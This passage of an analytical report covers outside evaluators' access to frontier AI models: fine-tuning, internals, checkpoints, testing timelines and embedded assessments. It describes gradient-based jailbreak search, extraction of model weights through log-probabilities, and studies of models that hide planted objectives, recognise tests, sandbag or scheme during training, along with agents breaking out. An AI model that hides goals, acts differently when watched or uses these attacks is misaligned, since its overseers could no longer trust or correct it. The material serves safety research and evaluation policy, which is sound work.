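The developer also needs a secure service through which outsiders can upload examples, train the model and query the trained model without copying the weights. A company that already sells fine-tuning has much of this in place, but it would have to switch off the filter for evaluators and protect the results more strictly. Tlaie and Farrell list theft, manipulation and leaks of data among the dangers of remote evaluation, and recommend combining secure hardware, physical precautions and contracts. They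 would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises but consider this unfeasible for now. Charnock and colleagues point out that setting up such safeguards takes experienced staff, whom a developer may lack or need elsewhere.

Each successful run can also produce a version of the model that is more dangerous than the product, which the developer has to guard and eventually delete. The evaluator's training data needs protection too, because it could help an attacker fine-tune a model in the same way. OpenAI kept its adversarially trained versions of gpt-oss private and published only an outline of the method. Developers that sell filtered fine-tuning already accept some of this risk. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which ten training examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5.

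It is unclear whether any developer has let outsiders fine-tune a closed model without filters before its release. METR and SecureBio have described versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, but they don't mention being able to train the model. Other evaluators may have had that ability under confidential contracts. The gpt-oss review came close in one respect, because OpenAI also gave the reviewers transcripts from a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini, a closed model. The reviewers could look for mistakes in its training and testing, but they couldn't try a different method to see whether it would reveal more.

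## Examining internals and weights

Besides fine-tuning a model, evaluators can study it unchanged by examining the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A developer can give them access to a few of these numbers, such as next-token probabilities, or to all of them along with the weights.

### What each kind of access allows

An evaluator who can see token probabilities doesn't have to ask the same question many times to estimate how likely each answer is. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, add that some standard measures require probabilities, such as the Brier score, which penalises confident wrong answers. The evaluator needs more repeats if the model reasons before it answers, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning it happened to write in that run.

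An evaluator with access to a model's gradients can use them to compute prompts that get past its safeguards. The evaluator chooses the start of a harmful answer, such as "Sure, here are the steps", and calculates the loss on those words, which falls as the model becomes more likely to write them. The evaluator then uses the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if a different token stood at each place in the prompt. A program shortlists the most promising replacements, tests them, keeps the best and repeats the process. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so Casper and colleagues think that people and black-box searches would be very unlikely to find them. Attackers already use this method indirectly on closed models, by computing a prompt on an open model and trying it on the closed one. This has worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. An evaluator with the closed model's own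 gradients can search it directly, so a failed search is better evidence that the safeguards hold.

Activations can show what information a model is using. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tell conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. An evaluator who can only prompt the model can collect even-handed answers and hope they are typical. With access to activations, the evaluator can also train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no probe succeeds, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to the user's politics. If one does, the evaluator has learned less, because a model can register a fact about the user without acting on it.

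Steering tests whether the information affects behaviour. The evaluator runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, for example whether the text describes a test, and averages the difference in activations:

v = average(h with a test) − average(h without a test)

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer. Adding a multiple of v to h while the model runs pushes the model towards representing the situation as a test, and subtracting it does the opposite. If this changes the model's behaviour more than random changes of the same size do, that representation probably influences what the model does.

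An evaluator that holds a copy of the weights can do all this without asking the developer. It can keep its questions secret, repeat a test a year later, and be sure that nobody has changed the model during testing. It still has to check that customers are using the same version.

### Looking for a planted objective

Researchers can test these methods by hiding something in a model and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a Claude model to favour whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a program that grades answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Claude model was trained. It first learned from invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52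 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

Four teams examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). People can't repeat such a search once they know the answer, so later researchers have used AI agents as auditors. Researchers can run an agent many times, with and without a given tool, and count how often it succeeds.

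Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave such agents a new way to read activations, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two more copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, ‖h − ĥ‖², so a text that omits something important tends to score badly. The trained autoencoders recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. Their texts also include made-up content, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the conversation. The researchers therefore trust broad themes more than details, and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several tokens.

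Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with this tool found the hidden motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of audits without seeing the training data. Agents without it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other tools for reading internals. Earlier successes had depended on tracing the odd behaviour back to the training data, so finding the motivation without that data is a real advance. However, most audits still failed, and the researchers had adjusted the marking scheme to credit evidence from internals. Agents that could search all the training data did worse than agents that could search only the first stage, which contained the invented study, because they tended to look for the cause in later stages.

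Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of flaws. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour in using either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

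| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and replies that begin with words the auditor supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat and messages the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat and raw text for the model to continue, without the chat format | 58.0% |

The three best tools were black-box methods in which a second AI wrote a varied batch of prompts. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four points on the models trained more strongly against confession. On one model, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can label, raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. With two of the black-box tools, the agent succeeded in 15.

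Part of the problem was that the agent used the white-box tools badly. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults. In another case, the sparse autoencoder gave a good clue by pointing to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor might do better. For now, the results suggest that a developer could help evaluators a good deal by letting them write the start of the model's reply or drop the chat format, neither of which requires giving them access to activations.

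*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a planted loyalty that five black-box techniques never detected, even when the auditors knew what activated it.

All these flaws differ from natural ones. Researchers planted them with short, narrow training, which earlier work suggests changes a small and recognisable part of a model's activations. A flaw that developed gradually throughout training might be more widely spread and harder to find, and there might be no incriminating document to trace it to. But the researchers also trained their models to resist questioning, and a model with a natural flaw may not have had such training. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which planted flaws best resemble those of future models, and recommend testing tools on many kinds. The success rates are therefore better for comparing tools than for predicting how often an audit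 of a real product would succeed.

### Awareness that the model does not mention

Models develop evaluation awareness in ordinary training, so evaluators don't have to plant it. Anthropic looked for it in Claude Mythos Preview before release. In automated audits, another AI put the model into difficult scenarios, and Anthropic excluded those that mentioned testing. It then applied the explanation-writing half of the autoencoder to one token at the start of each of the model's turns.

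Anthropic found no sign that the model was aware of being tested in 83.0 per cent of the turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4 per cent and awareness in 7.6 per cent. Apollo Research reports unspoken awareness in 6.5 per cent and spoken awareness in 0.8 per cent. The remaining 0.3 percentage points are probably turns where awareness showed in both the text and the activations, since Anthropic's chart has a category for these. In one audit, a user asked the model to help buy highly enriched uranium. The model refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the explanations of its activations described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

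A later figure of 16 per cent comes from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a different way of counting. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the explanation of any one of them mentioned a test. If such mentions occurred independently, a rate of about one token in 290 would be enough to produce 16 per cent. The rise from 6.5 to 16 per cent therefore doesn't show that awareness increased.

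| Material | Model | What counts as one case | Awareness in the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated safety audits | Mythos Preview | A turn | 6.5%, unspoken only |
| The same audits | Mythos Preview | A separate conversation | 28.7%, unspoken only |
| Anthropic's own coding sessions | Mythos Preview | A turn, of about 2,700 in 465 sessions | 0.3% (7 turns) |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | Opus 4.6 | A transcript, judged on 50 tokens | 16% |
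| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | Opus 4.6 | A problem, judged on 50 tokens | 26% |
| Anthropic's own coding sessions | Opus 4.6 | A transcript, of 50, judged on 50 tokens | 4% (2 transcripts) |

The two flagged coding sessions with Opus 4.6 were conversations about designing evaluations, so they were arguably false alarms. Nobody can check the other figures against what the model really believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurement changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away, and rewriting prompts to look more realistic never increased it. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the activations showed less awareness than the text did, so the method misses cases. The researchers recommend using it to compare tests, not to estimate how often a model is aware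 of being tested.

Anthropic also used steering to test whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour. It suppressed the relevant activations in an early version of Mythos Preview, much as Apollo and OpenAI had deleted o3's written remarks about tests. Bad behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model helped more with misuse. The effect on deception and power-seeking was small, and the steered model still behaved better than two earlier Claude models did without steering. This is fairly reassuring about that version. Stronger steering might have revealed more, but Anthropic avoided it because it made the model's output strange.

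An outside evaluator who could read only the model's text would have missed about six in seven of the turns that showed awareness, and couldn't have suppressed the awareness to see what changed. Anthropic chose which transcripts to leave out, which tokens to read and how to grade the explanations, and outsiders couldn't try other choices on the same model. Anthropic released its code and autoencoders for several open models, so outsiders can test the method but not the finding itself. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a result that weakens its own safety tests, since few people outside the company could have noticed if it had left the result out.

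Apollo Research, writing with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that external evaluators should get access equivalent to whatever the developer's own evaluation relied on. That includes a version of the model that they can steer away from test awareness. Such access is still needed, since Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 also showed significant test awareness that it didn't always express.

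### What an interface can leak

Developers worry that outsiders could use a model's internal numbers to reconstruct it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that outsiders can recover part of a model even from the scores behind its ordinary outputs.

The calculation works because a model's last layer computes the scores for all its tokens, perhaps 100,000 of them, from a much shorter list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden dimension, or width. In symbols, z = W·g, where g is the short list, W is the last layer's table of weights and z is the list of scores. In a toy model with five tokens and a width of two, every score is a fixed mixture of the same two numbers, say 3a + b for one token and a − 2b for another. Once an attacker has two independent lists of scores, every later list will be a combination of those two, which reveals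 that the width is two.

For a real model, the attacker sends more random prompts than the model's width, h, stacks the resulting lists of scores into a matrix and counts its independent directions. Rounding errors blur the count, but the strength of the directions drops sharply after the last real one. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the method estimated 2,047. The same calculation also recovers the last layer's weights, apart from an unknown h-by-h matrix that mixes their columns.

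OpenAI's interface showed only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues raised four tokens at a time into the top five, compared their scores with that of the fifth token, and subtracted the boost to recover the original differences. OpenAI permitted the attack and confirmed the model widths the researchers had inferred.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
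|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The leak is a weak reason to refuse log-probabilities to a few known evaluators. A rival could use the width to guess a model's size, but one layer is a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the others. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack costs about ten times as much if customers can't combine score-raising with log-probabilities, so a developer could give evaluators log-probabilities without score-raising. Bucknall and colleagues think contracts could deal with the remaining risk, and Charnock and colleagues note that frontier companies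 have made log-probabilities available before.

Sharing activations requires more care because they can reveal the model's weights. An evaluator that sees both a layer's inputs and the weighted sums that come out can solve for the weights as in a set of simultaneous equations. With enough such pairs, it could in principle recover one layer after another. Casper and colleagues warn of this risk and suggest that someone should rule on the matter when a developer objects to a particular request.

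### Using internals without holding the weights

A restricted interface keeps the weights on the developer's servers. The evaluator submits a program, and the servers run it on the model and return the results. In one design that Casper and colleagues describe, evaluators develop their programs on a mock model with mock data, then submit them to run on the real model. The developer can limit the results, for example by returning a probe's score for each conversation instead of the activations.

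In this design, however, the evaluator has to trust the developer. Bucknall and colleagues object that the developer reads and approves all the code, so it can learn the test questions and train the model on them. It could also run the tests on a different version from the one it sells. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the machine.

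Secure enclaves are meant to protect both the developer and the evaluator. An enclave is a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read, and it can prove cryptographically which program it is running. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The trial used an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. Bucknall and colleagues noted that the early work was limited to benchmark tests and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

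Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot in August in which AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on unreleased prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses. The pilot partly answers Tlaie and Farrell, who had written that it was unknown whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data.

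The Gemini pilot protected the test questions, but the evaluators still worked with prompts and responses. An enclave could also run a program that reads activations. But researchers studying internals usually look at something, form a guess and look again, which is slow if both sides must approve each program in advance.

On-site work suits that kind of research better. The evaluator uses the weights on the developer's machines, in a room the developer controls, which makes them hard to copy. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. But visits are expensive, and an evaluator working on the developer's computers may struggle to keep its questions secret. Tlaie and Farrell add that AI has no equivalent of the agency, and that governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying.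 Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own staff may be a greater leak risk than outside evaluators, because rivals regularly try to hire them.

### Immature tools and too few evaluators

Developers can reply that this effort would bring little benefit, because the tools are immature and few outsiders know how to use them. There is good evidence that the tools are immature. White-box tools did worse than clever prompting in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, and several tools looked promising in the sandbagging contest only after Taylor and colleagues knew which models were sandbagging. Natural language autoencoders also take a lot of computation. Training one for an open model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, after an initial round of fine-tuning. Reading a single activation takes about 500 tokens of output, so evaluators can't apply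 the method to every token of a long transcript.

This is a reason not to rely on white-box results alone, but it hardly justifies refusing access, since Anthropic considered the same tools good enough to use in its own pre-release checks. It also doesn't apply to gradients, which evaluators can use to search for attacks without interpreting anything.

The shortage of evaluators is a more practical obstacle. Tlaie and Farrell accept that much of the necessary infrastructure doesn't exist yet, but argue that waiting would let poor practices become established. They propose starting with the most capable models. Evaluators can practise on open models, such as Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 examples, but this won't show them how well the tools work on the largest closed models. They can test that only if developers give them access.

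## Which version is tested, and for how long

Whatever method an evaluator uses, the results describe the version of the model it examined. The developer may keep changing the model until launch, so even a thorough evaluation can describe a version that no customer will use. More time makes an evaluation more thorough, but it usually means starting with a less finished version.

### What changes before release

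After the first and longest stage of training, developers train a model further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. They call this post-training, and they save checkpoints during it, which Anthropic calls snapshots. They also add filters, a system prompt and tools to turn the model into a product. Some let customers choose how much work the model puts into an answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes an "effort" setting that controls how many tokens the model uses to reason, use tools and answer.

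Any of these changes can make an earlier test result wrong for the shipped model, and the error can go either way.

| What changes after the test | The result understates the danger if | The result overstates the danger if |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The model becomes more capable or picks up a bad habit | The model loses a bad habit or some of its skill |
| Filters | The evaluator met stricter filters than customers will | The evaluator tested without filters that work well in the product |
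| System prompt | New instructions tell the model to act without asking first | New instructions confine it to a narrow job |
| Tools | The product can run code or search the web and the checkpoint could not | The evaluator supplied tools that the product lacks |
| Reasoning effort | Customers can choose more effort than the evaluator used | The evaluator used more effort than customers can choose |

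Developers can deal with some of these problems in advance. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, for example, signatories should test a model with tools and supporting software like those they plan for the product. Further training is harder to allow for because it can improve some abilities while weakening others. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.5, including helpful-only ones, and found that some did better on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and others on hacking or autonomous work. It therefore counted scores from all the snapshots in its final assessment, and many of its dangerous-capability results are the highest score any snapshot achieved.

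Taking the highest score from any snapshot on each test is cautious, but it slightly overstates ability. If five equally able snapshots would each average 50 per cent on a test of 100 questions, chance would spread their actual scores, and the highest would average about 56 per cent. Overestimating ability is the right error to make when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. But the combined scores may not describe any single model, including the one Anthropic shipped.

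Results about behaviour carry over between versions even less reliably than results about ability. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that as training went on, the model more often wrote about being tested, and its internal representations of test scenarios as artificial grew stronger. As with o3, a drop in lying between an early snapshot and the final version could therefore reflect greater honesty or better recognition of tests. An evaluator needs both versions to detect the drop, and can then try to suppress awareness of being tested in each and see whether the difference remains.

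### Carrying a result over

To judge whether a test result applies to the released model, a reader needs to know which checkpoint the evaluator tested, what the developer changed afterwards, and whether anyone repeated the test on the final version.

Published descriptions of the checkpoint are often vague. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists tests on an "early" snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a "near-final" checkpoint of GPT-5.4 and a "representative final checkpoint" of GPT-5.5. Apollo found that the Opus 4 snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. That result was alarming, but it wasn't enough to predict how the released Opus 4 would behave. "Representative" is more useful than "early", but an evaluator who sees only the versions it receives has to trust the developer that the description is accurate. Google gave the outside testers of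 Gemini 2.5 Pro a named version, Preview 05-06. A fingerprint would be better still. This is a short code computed from the model's weights that changes if any weight changes. A developer could publish one for the tested checkpoint and one for the shipped model without revealing anything about either.

If the two versions differ, the reader needs a list of changes and some way to judge whether they matter. The Code of Practice excuses a new model from external evaluation for a particular risk if the model is at least about as safe as an older one that has already passed an assessment. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm. The new model must score no higher on short tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question. There must also be no known difference in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise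 the risk. Developers could apply the same conditions to a checkpoint and its successor. But the developer makes the comparison, and the short tests cover only abilities, so a change in the model's honesty could go unnoticed.

A retest by the evaluator is more convincing. It can be much smaller than the original evaluation, but a small retest will catch only large changes. If the checkpoint solves 60 of 100 tasks and the shipped model solves 65 of another 100, the difference could easily be due to chance. The gap would have to be about 13 points to be significant at the usual 95 per cent level. Giving both versions the same tasks makes the comparison more sensitive.

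Developers differ in how they check whether findings from an early version apply to the final one. The Future of Life Institute reports that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Anthropic summaries of their first findings, which Anthropic tried to reproduce and compared with its own results for the snapshots and the final version. That is sensible engineering, but it lets the party with the most at stake decide whether a bad result still applies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it gave assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates, so they could make the comparison themselves. It did the same with GPT-5. However, it described the o3 safeguards it gave the UK AI Security Institute as an early version, so any findings about them needed a separate retest.

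A single comparison can also mix models from different stages of development. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) describes tests of whether models would sabotage safety research when acting as assistants in a simulated AI company. It compares three released models, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, with a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. The paper clearly identifies the snapshot, but a reader who sees only a ranking of the four models could easily mistake it for the product Anthropic had been selling since November 2025.

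The UK AI Security Institute recommends retesting a released system after significant changes, such as a model update, a new tool, a longer context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) or a new service for fine-tuning the model.

### How long evaluators have had

The Code of Practice says evaluators should have enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults in them, run them and analyse the results. It gives at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests, build software suited to the model or repeat failed runs.

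Few documented evaluations have lasted 20 business days. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the most convenient collection of dates. miclchen compiled it from system cards and evaluators' reports with the help of an AI model and checked only some of the entries. The last column converts the periods into business days.

| Model | Launch | Evaluator | Documented period | Working days |
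|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks | About 15 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks; first checkpoint on 10 July | 15 to 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Early snapshot from 22 September | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks; first checkpoint on 4 November | About 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Eight days from 13 November | 6 |
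| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days | 3 |

METR's work on GPT-5 came closest to the standard. METR shared preliminary results on 1 August, and if its access continued until the day before launch, it had the model for exactly 20 working days. The UK institute's access to Opus 4.6 fell furthest short, at about a seventh of the recommended time, although the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a week. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026 were also far too few to meet the standard. Many developers and evaluators publish no dates, so these cases may not be typical. There is no clear trend. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days for o1-preview in 2024 and seven for GPT-4.5 in early 2025 to two to three weeks for the OpenAI models in the table, but the UK institute's time with Anthropic's models stayed short.

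The longest testing periods on record are also the hardest to check, because the developers that reported them didn't name the evaluators, so nobody can ask them. In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 survey, xAI said that an outside evaluator had continuous access to Grok 4 for more than five weeks, and that it released the same version the evaluators had tested last. If so, xAI did better than the other developers on both counts. Google DeepMind said its longest period for Gemini 2.5 Pro was between three and five weeks.

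With too little time, an evaluator may be unable to reach any conclusion. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and the model launched on 5 February. Apollo expected that suitable experiments would take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Its refusal was more useful to the public than a reassuring report based on a few hurried tests. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing Apollo's decision in its system card, although it still released the model without the assessment.

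A longer evaluation can widen the gap between the version tested and the version released. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during the 20 business days before release. An evaluator could reduce this problem by spending three weeks building and debugging its tests on an early checkpoint, then running them on the launch candidate in the fourth week. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's outside testers snapshots from several stages of training, starting in early March 2024, more than two months before launch. An evaluator who receives only an early snapshot a week before launch has too little time and can't test the version that will be released.

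### The complaint that final tests come too late

Testing the version that ships for a full four weeks would still miss some risks. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testing only the final checkpoint comes too late. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company before its release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't test by sending prompts to a finished model. Models are also increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested.

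The timing of GPT-5's tests supports the first of these points. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external safety testing finished only after the company had deployed the model widely among its own staff. This means OpenAI itself was exposed to any dangers from the model before the evaluators had finished checking for them.

Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face breach of 2026, which arose during development. Apollo argues that no test of the final checkpoint could have caught it. That is surely right about the timing, but it doesn't prove that outsiders would have caught the breach if they had been there earlier. It is plausible that they would have, since OpenAI had missed several warning signs, as Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*.

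The Code of Practice also allows developers to keep outside evaluators away until training is nearly over. Signatories should run "lighter-touch" tests at suitable points throughout development, but these tests don't have to meet the standards for full evaluations, including the rules on outside evaluators. The full assessment is due before the model goes on the market.

### Examining the training run

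Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine how a model developed during post-training, as well as the final model. Apollo reasons that a good evaluator can find evidence of scheming in the final model unless two things are true: the model is good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it never does anything blatant while people are watching, and its reasoning is too obscure for researchers to work out how it would act in other circumstances.

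Both conditions might develop gradually. Partway through training, a model might write that it is giving the answer its grader wants so that training won't change its goals. Later training might remove such remarks without removing the goals, so an evaluator would find the evidence in the middle checkpoint but not in the last one. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether this will happen, but thinks scheming will probably be easier to detect during training than afterwards. It also accepts that scheming might emerge in a way that no checkpoint reveals.

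There is some evidence that relevant tendencies change during training. In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what their graders preferred over what users had asked for. Researchers could see this trend only by comparing checkpoints. It isn't scheming, since a model can try to score well without any hidden long-term plan.

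The simplest kind of assessment is to test checkpoints from different stages of the training run. The evaluator can send a fixed set of tests for the developer to run, or question the checkpoints directly through an interface. Direct questioning is better because the evaluator can follow up on an odd answer. Either way, the evaluator needs the raw chains of thought.

A deeper assessment would inspect the training data, including the tasks and scoring rules used in reinforcement learning and the model's recorded attempts. Tests of checkpoints still use artificial scenarios. It is worrying if a model deceives its graders in such a scenario, but if it did so in its real training and received high marks, then training was rewarding deception. The fix also depends on where the deception comes from. A developer can replace one faulty dataset fairly easily, but the problem is much harder to fix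 if hundreds of training tasks all reward deception slightly. Apollo worries that staff under pressure to launch will settle too quickly on the easy explanation.

Apollo also proposes a review of the developer's decisions during the run: what went wrong, what the staff noticed and what they did about it. Each fix may be reasonable, but a developer that keeps making changes until the warning signs disappear may only have hidden the fault. Suppose each attempt to fix a fault has a 20 per cent chance of removing it and a 10 per cent chance of only hiding it, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance that the fault is hidden is 10 per cent after one attempt, but rises to a third if the developer keeps trying until the model looks clean. An outsider who tests the final model sees the same clean result whether the fault is gone or hidden, so it helps to know how many attempts there were and what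 they involved.

Developers have good reason to worry about this access, because it exposes some of their most valuable secrets. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits into a few sentences, such as a new training method. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much leaves them, but it has to rely on confidentiality agreements to protect a method that an evaluator can remember. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. A developer could also run the evaluator's grading instructions over its data and return only the scores, although the evaluator would almost certainly need to see some raw data to improve the instructions.

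More basically, nobody yet knows how to do these assessments well. Apollo admits that no one has seen a scheming model emerge in ordinary training, so even an evaluator with perfect access wouldn't know for certain what to look for. Nor is there an agreed limit on how much a developer may intervene before a clean result becomes meaningless. Developers also know their own training runs far better than outsiders do, and Apollo has an interest in persuading them that they need help, because it plans to carry out such assessments. Apollo's best answer is that even a careful developer can't make its own assurances credible, because the evidence is too sensitive to publish, but an outsider can examine that evidence and report only the conclusion. OpenAI has begun to put this idea into practice with agreements, signed in November 2026, that give Apollo and METR access to some training checkpoints,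 as Mowshowitz reports.

### What versions and dates reveal about the developer

A developer risks little by giving evaluators an early checkpoint if it can change the model afterwards. It can cite a good result and respond to a bad one by saying that the finished model is different, which may be true. In the signalling example, this lowers p, the chance that a damaging finding reaches the public and remains credible, so an uncommitted firm has little to fear. Access to an early checkpoint with no retest is therefore weak evidence of commitment, even if the access is deep. The evidence is stronger if the developer promises in advance to identify the released version and let the evaluator repeat on it any test that went badly.

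Access to many checkpoints is harder for an uncommitted firm to accept. If the firm had trained a model to write more innocent-looking reasoning, the final version might show no sign of it, but the checkpoints from before and after the change could, especially when examined alongside the data. This works only if the evaluator chooses the checkpoints and can compare the company's account with the records. A log that the developer writes and edits provides little more assurance than a promise if the evaluator receives nothing else.

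Such records can also help evaluators tell a committed company from one that keeps its promises only when doing so is easy, which a test of the finished model can't do. A long training run usually includes a few moments when the safer choice would have slowed the work or made the model perform worse. What the staff did then is at least evidence of how the company behaves under pressure, though the sums involved are small compared with the cost of cancelling a product.

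Waiting for evaluators can be expensive. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex are both dated 5 February 2026 on Apollo's list, and a company that held its model back for three weeks in such a market might lose customers to a rival. The loss would be mostly the same whether or not the company was committed to safety, so a delay alone doesn't show which companies are committed. A committed company does get some benefit in return, since it can use those weeks for its own checks and would want to know about a serious fault before launch.

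Avoiding delay is also a weaker excuse for short access than it seems. Apollo points out that outsiders can examine checkpoints while training continues, without holding up the release. Only the last round of tests has to wait for the finished model. A developer could bind itself by publicly promising not to launch until the evaluator had completed that round, because anyone could compare the dates of the retest and the launch.

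## Working inside the company with employee-like access

Employee-like access lets evaluators examine how the developer's staff use a model and what happens when it misbehaves inside the company, as well as the model itself and its checkpoints. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement an embedded assessment. Their standard is the access given to employees who do similar risk assessments, or to senior alignment researchers. They expect embedded assessments to work best in the developer's offices, where evaluators can easily talk to staff and the company can control sensitive material better than over the internet.

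### What this level adds

Charnock and colleagues divide the access into infrastructure, documents and people. Infrastructure includes monitoring systems, training environments and the sandboxes, sealed off from other systems, where the company runs AI agents. Documents include agents' logs, test results and incident reports. Access to people can include formal interviews, meetings and membership in the company's messaging channels.

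Suppose a developer says in its safety report that an automated monitor checks the work of its AI agents. Evaluators who only have an API can't test this claim. Design documents would let them judge whether the monitor should work, and access to the live system would let them count how many of the agents' sessions the monitor reads. An engineer could tell them how long alerts wait before anyone opens them, which the documents may not record. If alerts wait up to three days, the evaluators can ask that same afternoon what the agents did during the longest wait. Charnock and colleagues count this freedom to pursue unexpected findings among the main benefits of working inside the company.

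METR says it carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One METR researcher spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its own AI agents, and found weaknesses. According to 4o4-ai, Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while some of METR's staff got a redacted version. METR could still use the findings in public, and they contributed to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents inside the participating companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

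### The Hugging Face investigation

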